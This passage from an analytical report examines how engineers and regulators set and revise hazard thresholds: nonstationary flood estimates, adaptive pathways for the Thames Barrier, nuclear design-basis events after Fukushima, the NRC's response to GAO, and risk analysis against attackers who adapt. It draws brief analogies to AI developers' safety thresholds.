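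The trend may still have made a difference. If uncertainty is so large that a 32% gap could be chance, the same data would often fail to reveal a real gap of that size, and a design flood that is 32% too small is a serious problem. Milly and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2015. They agreed that trend models increase variance and that a climate trend may not yet be detectable in flood records. But according to basic physics, a warming climate changes the water cycle, and the effect will keep growing over the decades a structure has to last. They argued that when there is good reason to suspect a trend, planners should worry about missing it as well as about seeing one that isn't there.

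Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, were more cautious after reworking three published analyses of American rivers. A trend model assumes that its trend will hold for the structure's entire life, so they would use one only if the analyst can identify a well-defined mechanism behind the change. Otherwise they would keep the stationary model and widen its uncertainty to allow for slow fluctuations. Even knowing the mechanism may not be enough to choose a design. Mondal (2015), in *Hydrologic Extremes and Risk Assessment under Non-stationarity*, found that the calculated risk in India's Krishna River delta depended heavily on how the trend was projected, even though persistent silting was known to be raising the annual peaks.

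The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Neither would design a dike by extending the trend in one river's past floods. They differ over what to do when physics gives good reason to expect change but no reliable figure for it. The critics have the better evidence about gauge records, and the 1,250-river test supports them. But that test covers past climates, so it provides little evidence of how well stationary predictions will do if warming speeds up. Milly and colleagues conceded in 2015 that nobody had yet found a suitable successor to stationarity.

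### What the agencies wrote into their rules

US federal agencies estimate flood frequencies with *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2019), known as Bulletin 17C. Its procedures apply to rivers whose flood statistics are stationary, meaning they don't change over time, and exclude watersheds where reservoirs, changes to the land or other nonstationarity have appreciably altered the floods. They fit no trend, add no adjustment factor and use no climate scenarios. The manual calls for studies of nonstationarity but, as USGS notes, offers no guidance on how to incorporate it. USGS has since worked with several Midwestern transportation departments on such a study and published a regression method for nonstationary floods in the north-central states.

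Rainfall estimates, which engineers use to size storm drains and culverts, are further along. The current national standard from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Atlas 14, assumes stationarity. Its replacement, Atlas 15, drops that assumption and is planned in two volumes. Volume 1 fits trends to past rainfall to estimate today's odds, much like the updated stationary method that did well on altered rivers. Volume 2 multiplies those estimates by adjustment factors from climate models to give odds for dates up to 2100.

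In 2025 the Commerce Secretary ordered a review of the second volume, and the *Daily Herald* reported that work on its projections had been on hold for months. Slides by Smith (2025) of NOAA described a final release with only one volume, of present-day estimates. The Association of State Floodplain Managers later reported, in *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, that both volumes would go ahead. NOAA had planned to release preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states at the beginning of 2026. As of May, it expected to release them by September, according to its *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026), which gave no separate date for the projections. NOAA was also still finishing a volume of Atlas 14 for several East Coast states.

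The same progress report shows how fragile the underlying records can be. During Hurricane Floyd in September 1999, an observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches of rain in one day, but the archive listed 1.10 inches. An error like that in a station's largest storm can noticeably shift the estimated odds, and it would distort a fitted trend more if it fell near either end of the record. Pooling data from nearby gauges helps. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) does this for the western Gulf Coast, because short records are an even bigger problem for trend models.

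England's Environment Agency, which is responsible for flood defence, publishes climate change allowances that designers add to a present-day estimate instead of fitting a trend. For rivers, the allowance is a percentage of the peak flow that depends on the catchment and the future period, and designers of more vulnerable buildings have to use a higher one. For the sea, it is a number of millimetres a year. In south-east England, the "higher central" allowance starts at 5.7 mm a year and rises to 13.1 mm by the end of the century, for a total of about 1.2 metres by 2125. The "upper end" allowance totals about 1.6 metres. The Agency derives these figures from national climate projections, so designers don't have to work with the scenarios directly. An older English rule added 20% to river flows everywhere. Local allowances should avoid some of the poor accuracy that Yu and colleagues found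 with a flat 25%, although any errors in the climate models will carry over to them.

Dutch rules used to require dikes to withstand a design water level, such as the 10,000-year level for the most populous part of the coast. But a dike can fail at a lower level, for example when water seeps underneath and carries away sand. Since January 2017, Dutch law has instead limited the annual probability of flooding for each stretch of dike, counting all the main ways it can fail. The limit is stricter where a breach would do more harm, and the aim is that by 2050 nobody behind the dikes will face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Engineers use climate scenarios to estimate the water levels that a dike strengthened today will face decades from now, and they can revise those estimates without changing the legal limit.

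Besides a maximum permitted probability of flooding, most stretches of Dutch dike have a stricter threshold called the signal value, typically about a third of that maximum. Once the probability exceeds the signal value, the water authority must report it and start preparing to strengthen the dike, so that the work can finish before the probability reaches the maximum. The time available depends on how fast the probability is changing. If it grows by 3% a year, it takes 37 years to triple. At 10% a year, it takes less than 12.

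### Adaptive pathways

The Dutch signal value is a simple case of a more general method. Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat set it out in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta as their example. Planners following this method don't pick a single forecast and build for it. They prepare several sequences of measures and let observations decide when to move from one measure to the next. In outline, they

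1. list the measures available, such as raising walls, storing floodwater on farmland or building a new barrier;
2. work out the condition at which each measure would stop meeting its objective, for example a certain rise in sea level (Haasnoot and colleagues call this an adaptation tipping point);
3. use several scenarios to estimate when that condition might arrive, and check which later measures would still be possible;
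4. subtract the lead time, meaning the years needed to put the next measure in place, to find the point at which they must decide;
5. monitor the sea level or whatever else the plan depends on, and switch when it reaches the trigger.

An adaptation tipping point is a physical condition and not a date, which is why the method copes well with a bad forecast. If the sea rises more slowly than expected, the tipping point arrives later and the same plan still applies. The trigger follows from a subtraction:

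trigger level = level at which the measure stops working − rise expected during the lead time

Step 3 matters because some measures rule out others. A city that lets developers build on its flood-storage land may save money for twenty years and then be unable to store floodwater there when that is the next measure it needs.

Waiting also has a financial advantage. Doss-Gollin (2020) modelled the choice between raising Dutch levees and buying insurance, and found that large but distant and uncertain changes such as sea level rise don't necessarily justify building right away. Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Adaptation to Multiscale Climate Variability* that what engineers can predict also varies with the length of the planning period. A measure that must work for only ten years needs a different forecast from one that must work for a century.

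### The Thames

London's main protection against storm surges is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river. The North Sea flood of 1953 prompted its construction, but Parliament did not authorise the work until 1972, and the barrier came into use in 1982. The designers allowed for rising water up to 2030, and later analysis suggested that, with improvements, the barrier could serve until about 2070.

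The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 cm by 2100, but included options that could cope with a rise of up to 2.7 metres in extreme water levels. These options range from improving the existing defences to building a new barrier further downstream. Under the 2023 update, the government must choose by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, and the upgraded or new barrier must be working by 2070.

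The Agency's sea level allowances can show how a 30-year lead time determines the trigger for a decision. Suppose the present system stops meeting its standard when the sea is 52 cm above its 2000 level, a limit assumed here because the higher central allowance reaches it in 2070. On that path, the latest year for a decision is 2040. The trigger is the rise expected by then, 24 cm, which is less than half of what the system can withstand. The table shows what would happen with the same trigger if the sea rose at other speeds.

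| Sea level path | Reaches the 52 cm limit | Latest safe decision | Rise by that year | Reaches the 24 cm trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 4 mm a year | 2130 | 2100 | 40 cm | 2060 |
| Higher central allowance | 2070 | 2040 | 24 cm | 2040 |
| Upper end allowance | 2060 | 2030 | 21 cm | 2035 |

If the sea rises slowly, London would start its new barrier 40 years earlier than necessary, which is expensive but safe. On the upper end path, the trigger comes five years too late. The new barrier would open in 2065, when the sea would be about 6 cm above the limit. Planners can avoid this by setting the trigger at 21 cm, or by tracking the speed of the rise as well as its height and deciding sooner if the rise accelerates. The Thames plan requires regular reviews for this reason. The 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

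### Noisy triggers and ignored ones

A trigger is only useful if planners can tell when they have reached it. Floods make poor triggers because they vary so much from year to year. On the example river, an engineer would need about 45 years of annual peaks before the estimated trend was likely to reach twice its standard error, a common test for detecting a trend. By then the odds of a rare flood would have nearly quadrupled. False alarms happen too. In the winter of 2013–14 the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, about as many closures as the Environment Agency thinks it can reliably manage in a year. But most of those closures were to reduce river flooding after exceptional rain, and the count fell back to single figures in the next few winters.

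The usual reply is to pick a steadier indicator, such as average sea level, which varies much less than the height of the worst surge. If the annual average scatters around its trend by 3 cm and rises by 5.7 mm a year, the same test needs only about 11 years of data. The Thames plan tracks ten indicators, including the condition of the defences and the number of barrier closures, so that one odd winter doesn't determine the decision. Planners can also set an early trigger that leads only to cheap preparation, such as a design study or a reservation of land, so that a false alarm does little damage. These replies work well for the sea, but the problem remains for rivers, and *Climate adaptation as a control problem* (Herman, Quinn and colleagues, 2020) includes better monitoring indicators among the open research needs in adaptive water planning.

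Officials may also see that a trigger is close and do nothing. The current government pays for a new barrier, while the people who benefit may live thirty years later, and a noisy indicator always gives someone a reason to ask for another five years of data. Defenders of adaptive planning answer that any plan can be put off, including a plan to build everything now, and that a published trigger at least makes the delay visible. The Dutch go further by writing the signal value into law and requiring water authorities to act on it. We have little evidence so far on whether officials act on triggers when they are under pressure to delay, because most of these plans are only about a decade old and London's largest decision is still years away.

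Sometimes the subtraction gives a trigger that the hazard has already passed. If a new Thames barrier took 60 years and sea level followed the upper-end path, the last safe year to decide would have been 2000. Monitoring can't help at that point, and the choice is between building at once with a generous margin and accepting more risk until the work is done. A frontier AI developer whose next safeguard takes a year to build could easily be in the same position, because capabilities can rise sharply within a year.

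## How did nuclear regulators revise the events a plant must withstand?

A nuclear plant is harder to adapt than a dike, which a water authority can raise in stages as the sea rises. The plant's builders fix the height of the site and the position of the pumps and generators before the reactor first runs, and the reactor may then run for 80 years. Regulators have to decide at the start how bad a flood, storm or earthquake the plant must survive (its design basis), and later what to do if that estimate looks too low. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has mostly kept the original design basis and required emergency equipment for anything worse. European regulators more often reassess the design basis, usually every ten years.

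### Choosing the design-basis event

The simplest method is to take the worst event on record and add a margin. US rules require a plant's safety systems to withstand the worst natural events in the history of the site and its surroundings, with enough margin to make up for records that are short, sparse or inaccurate. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), an audit of the NRC by the Government Accountability Office, describes this as part of the agency's "conservatism". The rule gives no figure for the margin, although the margin has to do most of the work. If a river's flood odds are constant and its years are independent, the largest flood in a stretch of n + m years is equally likely to come in any of them. So the chance that the next m years will bring a larger flood than the past n years did is

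m/(n + m)

With 100 years of records and a plant that runs for 40, the chance that the plant will see a flood higher than any on record is 40/140, or 29%. On the example river from the earlier sections, the 10,000-year flood is about nine feet higher than the 100-year flood.

For floods, engineers often calculate an upper bound instead, called the probable maximum flood. Meteorologists take the largest storms recorded in the region, increase the rainfall to what the air could have produced at its most humid, and place each storm where it would do the most harm. Hydrologists then run that rain through a model of the river. The result depends on which storms people happened to record, so it isn't a physical limit, despite its name. It also has no stated probability, so nobody can say how much rarer one plant's bound is than another's. The bound can rise as the climate warms, because air can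 hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming.

The third method sets a target frequency. NRC officials told GAO that for many hazards they aim for an event expected once in 10,000 to 10 million years. Members of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) have agreed to adopt safety requirements called reference levels. These require the design-basis event for each natural hazard to have an annual exceedance probability no higher than 1 in 10,000. Where nobody can calculate that probability with acceptable certainty, the operator must choose an event and justify that designing for it is equally safe.

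A plant built to that standard has a 0.4% chance of a larger flood in 40 years. Across 54 plants, the number operating in the US at the time of GAO's audit, the chance of at least one such flood is about 19%, assuming the floods are independent. A regulator that oversees many plants therefore has to plan for a flood larger than the standard, even if every estimate is right.

The estimates are also very uncertain, because engineers extrapolate from a century or so of measurements to an event expected once in ten thousand years. Geologists can help by dating the sediment that ancient floods and tsunamis left behind, but those deposits reflect past conditions. If the odds grew by 3% a year, as on the example river, a 10,000-year flood would become roughly a 1,000-year flood after 78 years. Over an 80-year life, the chance of a flood above the design level would be 3.2%, compared with 0.8% if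 the odds stayed constant.

### Cliff edges

The damage caused by an event slightly above the design level matters as much as the level itself. Steel and concrete structures are often stronger than the calculations assume, so an earthquake slightly larger than the design basis may do little damage. But floodwater that does no harm below the doorsill of the emergency generator room can disable every generator inside if it rises a few centimetres higher. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, meaning that a small change in conditions causes a sudden jump in the consequences.

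Put simply,

annual probability of core damage from floods = p × q

where p is the chance in a year of a flood above the design level, and q is the chance that the plant then fails to keep its fuel cool. At a cliff edge, q is close to one. With p at 1 in 10,000, floods alone would then use up the NRC's benchmark for core damage from all causes, which is also 1 in 10,000 a year.

An operator can reduce the risk tenfold by raising the protection until p is a tenth as large, which takes about 4.6 feet on the example river. Or it can add a backup that keeps the fuel cool in nine out of ten floods that exceed the design level. A backup is attractive when the odds are changing, because it reduces the risk however badly the engineers estimated p. But it works only if it survives the flood.

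### Fukushima Daiichi

The best-known failure to revise a design basis, at Fukushima Daiichi, came after several earlier revisions. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the plant on a coastal bluff that it had cut down from about 35 metres to 10, partly to reach solid rock and partly to make it easier to pump in seawater. Most of the emergency generators and electrical switchboards were in basements. Estimates of the tsunami the plant might face changed as follows.

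| Year | Basis | Height at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Wave from the 1960 Chile earthquake, as recorded at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Simulations using a new method from Japan's civil engineering society | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima, not adopted | 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual wave | About 14 m |

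TEPCO nearly doubled its design tsunami height between 1966 and 2009, and it raised the motors of some seawater pumps to match. But the 2002 method simulated the kinds of earthquake historically recorded for each stretch of coast, and the records showed no great tsunami earthquake directly off Fukushima. In July 2002, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that one could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, with about a 20% chance in 30 years. TEPCO tested that warning in its 2008 calculation by moving the source of a destructive 1896 tsunami south to Fukushima. Managers responded by asking the civil engineering society to study the question further, and built no new defences in the meantime. Geologists were also finding sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland, and simulations of that tsunami gave a height of about 9 metres at the plant.

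TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. As GAO recounts, the wave went over the seawall and caused a prolonged loss of power, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Units 5 and 6 stood about three metres higher. One air-cooled generator there kept running, and operators brought both reactors to a safe shutdown.

People still disagree about how much a better revision process would have helped. A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed a regulator too close to the industry. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. It reasoned that the earthquake was much larger than the one in the 2002 warning, so a seawall built for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight rooms could have prevented the accident.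 The dissent seems stronger on the engineering, because sealing the generator rooms or putting a generator on the hill behind the plant would have reduced q without anyone having to agree on how high the wave would be.

The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake, survived a wave of about 13 metres. It was also first designed for a tsunami of only about 3 metres, but its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea.

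Each official revision at Fukushima improved the calculation for a fixed list of earthquakes, while evidence that the list was too short went to a committee with no deadline. An AI developer could make a similar mistake with a capability threshold if it kept refining its measurement of one route to harm after attackers had found another.

### The American response

An NRC task force issued its report in July 2011, and the agency acted on the task force's most urgent recommendations in March 2012. It told every operator to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards using current methods. A separate order told operators to prepare for an event worse than the design basis.

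Bloomberg reporters reviewed the operators' filings in 2019 and found that at 54 of about 60 plants, at least one kind of flood exceeded what the plant was designed for. At 53 of them, intense rain falling on the site itself exceeded the design. Designers of older plants had often given such rain little attention, and it may leave only shallow water around the buildings. River floods exceeded the design at 25 plants and storm surges at 19. Most of these plants could show in a narrower evaluation that the extra water would not disable essential equipment. According to GAO, only six went on to a full "integrated assessment" of how the plant would respond, and the NRC found no need to require modifications at any plant.

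In practice, the NRC treated the new flood estimates as beyond-design-basis events. The old design basis remained the legal standard for the plant's permanent safety systems, and the order on emergency equipment covered the rest. The industry's answer to that order was a programme called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It assumes that the plant has lost its normal power supply and its usual means of getting rid of heat, whatever the cause, and works in three phases:

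1. Operators keep the fuel cool with what is already installed, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps.
2. They connect portable pumps and generators stored on site.
3. More equipment arrives from one of two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix.

The NRC concluded that the depots could supply any US plant within 24 hours. No plant had needed them by the time of GAO's audit, so the third phase had never been used in a real emergency. GAO also found that the Phoenix depot is in an area of high flood hazard and high or very high wildfire hazard.

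NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the order, along with another requiring water-level instruments in spent fuel pools, into a permanent regulation, 10 CFR 50.155. The commissioners approved it by three votes to two and gave operators two years to comply, as Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reported. The majority cut a good deal from the NRC staff's draft, which would have required operators to account for the recalculated floods and earthquakes and to have an "integrated response capability" joining the new strategies to each plant's existing emergency procedures. Under the final text, operators need only give the equipment reasonable protection against natural events as large as those assumed in the plant's design basis.

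The majority argued that a general requirement was unnecessary because the agency was already dealing with the new hazard estimates plant by plant. The dissenters replied that plants would be preparing for outdated hazards. The disagreement matters because its outcome affects q. The table compares ways of improving a plant that is designed for a 10,000-year flood and has a cliff edge at that level. The last column assumes that the odds of such floods have grown tenfold, as they would after 78 years of 3% annual growth.

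| Plant | Annual chance of core damage from floods today | After the odds grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flood protection raised to the 100,000-year level | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Backup equipment that works nine times in ten | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same equipment, if half of such floods also destroy it | About 1 in 18,000 | About 1 in 1,800 |

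Backup equipment can reduce risk as much as a higher wall, but it loses most of that benefit if a flood that reaches the main equipment often reaches the backup too. Neither measure stops the risk from rising as floods become more likely, so an operator who never re-estimates p won't know that the risk at the plant in the third row has returned to its original level.

FLEX still has considerable advantages. Operators could introduce it within a few years, whereas raising an existing reactor is impossible, and it helps with events that nobody listed. Utility Dive's *NRC should assess if its reactor licensing process adequately considers climate risks* quotes GAO's Frank Rusco crediting the NRC with being "a bit ahead of the game on flooding because of Fukushima", but also notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists and others thought the 2019 rule too weak. The critics are right that the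 equipment needs more protection. A second layer is supposed to help when the design basis is wrong, so equipment protected only up to the design basis is most exposed in the events it is meant for.

France's regulator instead required a "hardened core" of equipment at each plant, including an extra diesel generator for every reactor, built to survive events more severe than the design basis. For earthquakes, the equipment had to withstand shaking expected no more than once in 20,000 years. This protection took longer to put in place, and the state-owned operator EDF finished installing the generators about two years after the original deadline.

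### Reviewing the hazard every ten years

European Union law requires operators to reassess the safety of each nuclear installation at least every ten years. In this periodic safety review, the operator compares the plant with current standards and current knowledge of its hazards, then proposes reasonable improvements. In France, the regulator uses the review to set the conditions under which a reactor may run for another decade.

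If a flood's odds grow by 3% a year, they rise by about a third between ten-yearly reviews. The reviews therefore limit how outdated an estimate can become, provided they reassess the hazard and somebody acts on the result. Japan had ten-yearly reviews before 2011, but its rules did not require operators to reassess external hazards such as tsunamis in those reviews. At the Blayais plant in France, EDF knew that a dike needed raising but had postponed the work. In December 1999, a storm pushed water over the dike and flooded rooms containing safety equipment. The main criticisms of the European system are that a review can be too narrow, can produce a long list of upgrades that take most of the next decade to build, and can encourage people to leave a problem for the next scheduled date.

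The US came close to adopting a similar rule for natural hazards. Recommendation 2.2 of the 2011 task force was that operators should confirm their flood and earthquake hazards every ten years. The NRC's staff proposed an internal monitoring process instead, and the commissioners approved it in 2017. Under NRC's *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazard Information (POANHI)*, agency experts collect new data and models, screen them for any significant effect on safety, and refer serious issues to other NRC programmes. The process leaves out man-made hazards, such as a new pipeline near a plant, because the NRC considers that these change through separate, well-defined events, while knowledge of natural hazards changes gradually. (The NRC deals with deliberate attacks under separate security rules.)

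The two systems also place the burden of proof differently. In a periodic review, the operator must show that the plant is still safe enough to keep operating. Under the NRC's "backfit" rule, the agency must generally show that a new requirement would add substantial protection at a justifiable cost, unless the change is necessary for adequate protection. This gives American operators more certainty about their investments, but it makes an old design basis hard to change.

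Defenders of continuous oversight can point to the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska. In 2010, NRC inspectors found that the plant couldn't protect itself against the flood it was supposed to withstand, and the operator strengthened its defences. The following summer, the Missouri River surrounded the plant for weeks without causing a nuclear accident. A review scheduled for 2015 would have come too late for that flood. But the inspectors were enforcing the existing flood level, not asking whether it was still right.

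### The British approach to climate change

Operators regulated by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) design for natural events with an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, estimated conservatively. They must also check whether a slightly more severe event would have far worse consequences (a "cliff-edge effect"). They have to allow for the reasonably foreseeable effects of climate change over the life of the facility, and they review each site's safety case about every ten years. ONR schedules reviews of its own guidance as well. *External Hazards* (2023), the guide its inspectors use, is due for its next major review in October 2028.

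Developers of new coastal plants also consider a "credible maximum" scenario, in which the climate changes much more than expected. They don't have to build for it immediately, but they must show that they could adapt the site if it began to happen. At Sizewell C in Suffolk, engineers designed the main sea defence so that a later generation can raise it. This is the same adaptive planning used on the Thames, and it carries the same risk that a later generation will put off the work. Campaigners against Sizewell C have argued that, before construction goes ahead, regulators should fully assess any barriers the site might need later.

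### GAO's criticism and the NRC's reply

GAO's 2024 audit found that the NRC relied mainly on historical data when licensing plants and did not use site-specific climate projections to set their design bases. By January 2024, the NRC had renewed the licences of 49 of the 54 operating plants. In a renewal, it reviews how a plant's components are ageing but does not reassess natural hazards, so most plants were operating on hazard assessments more than 40 years old. Operators recalculated flood and earthquake hazards after Fukushima, which partly updated these assessments, but the NRC had not required them to use climate projections.

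GAO also criticized the monitoring process. The NRC assessed one hazard at a time, mostly in reaction to new information, and had no schedule for hazards other than earthquakes. Several regional managers and on-site inspectors had never heard of the process. It is slow even for earthquakes. Researchers published a new model of ground shaking for the central and eastern US in December 2018, and the NRC selected 13 plants for further assessment. Martinez Navedo (2025), in *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information Periodic Report*, listed eight plants with finished reports and expected the last of the other five reports in late 2025, seven years after the model was published.

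In one case in the audit, the NRC raised a limit to accommodate the hazard. In 2014, drought and algae made the cooling water at Florida's Turkey Point plant hotter than the 100°F its licence allowed. The NRC agreed not to enforce the limit for a while, then permanently raised it to 104°F. The change used up four degrees of whatever safety margin there was, in a place where GAO expects further warming. It may still have been safe, since the old limit could have contained more margin than the plant needed.

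The NRC told GAO in 2024 that the recommendations matched work already under way. In June 2025, however, Martinez Navedo, then head of the NRC division responsible for external hazards, wrote that the agency disagreed with the report. He wrote that the NRC's layers of conservatism covered any plausible combination of present and future natural hazards during a plant's licensed life. Officials had also told GAO that using climate projections would make risk assessments more uncertain, and that no trend in the historical data showed a need for the projections.

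The uncertainty argument resembles the case against fitting trends to short flood records, and it has some merit. But leaving out the projections doesn't make the future more certain. The lack of a historical trend is also weak evidence, because a short record can easily fail to show a real trend.

The NRC may well be right about the margins at many plants. In 2020, a storm with winds of up to 130 miles an hour cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged two cooling towers, but the backup generators started and the reactor shut down safely. The agency also fairly objects that GAO's maps place 60 of 75 operating and closed plants in areas of high flood hazard without accounting for the plants' elevation or flood defences.

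According to GAO, the NRC lacked an assessment demonstrating that the margins are large enough. On the example river, where the typical annual peak rises by 0.06 feet a year, each foot of spare height offsets about 17 years of the trend. Five spare feet would be enough to maintain a plant's original level of protection for 80 years, but one foot would not. The same calculation for real plants would be rough, but it would show which sites have little margin, which a general assurance about conservatism cannot do.

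### What had changed by late 2026

In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Response to GAO-24-106326* (September 2024), the NRC promised to review the latest national climate assessment and check whether its regulatory guides needed updating. The following year's monitoring report described three new events, including heavy rain at the Perry plant in Ohio and a storm surge near a closed plant in Florida, and concluded that none required regulatory action. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the NRC's chairman, still listed guidance on climate projections among the agency's unfinished priorities and said the NRC had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025.

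Meanwhile, the NRC has been rewriting its rules because an executive order of May 2025 told it to concentrate safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". In July 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed general definitions of design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, with draft guidance that sorts events by how often they are likely to start. Only future applicants would have to use the definitions, but existing operators could adopt them. According to NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), slides for a public meeting in August, operators would analyse design-basis events with traditional conservative methods. They could use realistic assumptions for beyond-design-basis events, provided they examined the main uncertainties and any cliff-edge effects. Events too rare for either category would need no analysis unless another regulation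 required it. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

Explicit frequencies would improve on "historical maximum plus margin", because people would have to state how rare the event is supposed to be. They would also make the date of the estimate more important. Suppose the boundary between the two categories is 1 in 10,000 a year, a figure already used in one industry method. An event with a probability of 1 in 12,000 a year would fall just outside the design basis. If that probability grew by 3% a year, the event would cross the boundary in a little over six years, but the plant's analysis would still be based on the more lenient treatment unless somebody updated the estimate.

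The same proposal would lengthen the time between some decisions. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a renewed operating licence could last up to 40 years instead of 20. Chairman Ho Nieh said the package would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", although the agency relies on conservatism to cover climate change. The NRC also proposes to remove the expiry date from early site permits, which approve a location before anyone applies to build there, but applicants could rely on time-sensitive safety information for only 20 years without updating it. If licence renewals continue not to reassess natural hazards, the permit holder for an empty site might have to update its flood data sooner than the operator of a running plant.

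## How are thresholds set against attackers who adapt?

Nuclear plants have to withstand both floods and attackers. Raising a flood wall doesn't change the odds of high water, but an attacker who finds a stronger gate can look for another entrance, wait for a better moment or pick another target. Because the chance of an attack depends partly on the defences, a defender can't estimate it from past attacks the way an engineer estimates the chance of a flood from past water levels.

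### When the attack moves

Suppose a company has two depots, and thieves make ten attempts a year. They succeed 50% of the time at depot A and 40% of the time at depot B. The thieves know this, so they make all ten attempts at A, and five succeed. The company can afford to cut the success rate either to 10% at A alone or to 30% at both depots.

| Company's choice | Thefts a year, forecast from past attempts | Thefts a year after the thieves adjust |
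|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Strengthen A only | 1 | 4 |
| Strengthen both | 3 | 3 |

B looks safe in the company's records because nobody has attacked it, so a company that bases its forecast on those records will choose the wrong option. In practice, some thieves might give up instead of moving. If fewer than two-thirds of them moved to B, strengthening A alone would be the better choice. But the company can't learn from its records what share would move, because the thieves have never had a reason to.

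Past success rates can mislead too. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give invented figures for two types of attack and two groups of attackers:

| | Successes with attack type A | Successes with attack type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
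| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A's overall success rate is four times as high only because the elite group has mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen defences against type A. If the new defences push both groups towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A record of AI misuse could mislead in the same way. If only novices have tried a certain kind of attack with AI, their failures are weak evidence of how a skilled group would do.

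### The dispute over terrorism risk

Brown and Cox were criticising the US Department of Homeland Security, which after 2001 took up probabilistic risk assessment, a method first developed for reactor accidents. It multiplies three estimates:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

The formula for AI misuse in the first section, N × P × h, has the same form, so the criticism also applies to it.

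Multiplying the average number of attempted attacks by the average chance of success works only if the two are unrelated, and attackers make them related by choosing when to strike. Suppose an attack would have a 10% chance of success on half of all days and a 50% chance on the other half. The average is 30%, but an attacker who waits for one of the better days will succeed half the time.

An estimate of which attacks are most likely can also become wrong if attackers learn of it. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, since the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, since they probably wouldn't work.

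Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do research of their own. In the paper's main example, an attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. On these estimates the attacker will choose B, so the defender should apparently put everything into stopping B. But the attacker may first be able to find out whether a plan would work. The expected deaths, worked out from the paper's figures, are:

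| What the attacker can find out first | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work, choosing A if both would | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is better only if the attacker learns nothing useful. Defending against both leads to 60,000 more expected deaths in that case, but 198,000 fewer in the worst case. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across everything the attacker might know.

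Ezell and colleagues had defended the three-part formula in 2010 as a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or a storm, depends on what the analyst knows. In a letter responding to the critique, Ezell and Collins added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. They also disputed the claim that experts predict conflicts no better than chance, citing a Pentagon early-warning project with a target of 80% accuracy.

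Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't allow for knowledge that only the attacker has, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also quoted an evaluation of the early-warning project. A naive model could come close to the accuracy target by relying largely on whether a conflict was already under way, but a model using only this information would miss every new conflict.

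The critics are right about the formula, but the complaint about scale has some merit. The last table is short because its attacker has only two plans. A government protecting thousands of targets has to decide which attackers and plans to consider, and for that it needs the same experts whose judgement Brown and Cox distrust.

### Describing the attacker

Nuclear security regulators describe an attacker, called the design-basis threat, and require each plant to be able to defeat it, instead of estimating how often attacks will come. The public American version is in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*). For sabotage, it describes well-trained people who carry automatic weapons and explosives, know which equipment to target, and are willing to die. They may attack in several groups through several entrances, with help from an insider. Operators must also prepare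 for an internal threat, bombs delivered by land vehicle or boat, and a cyberattack. Restricted documents specify the number of attackers and their exact weapons.

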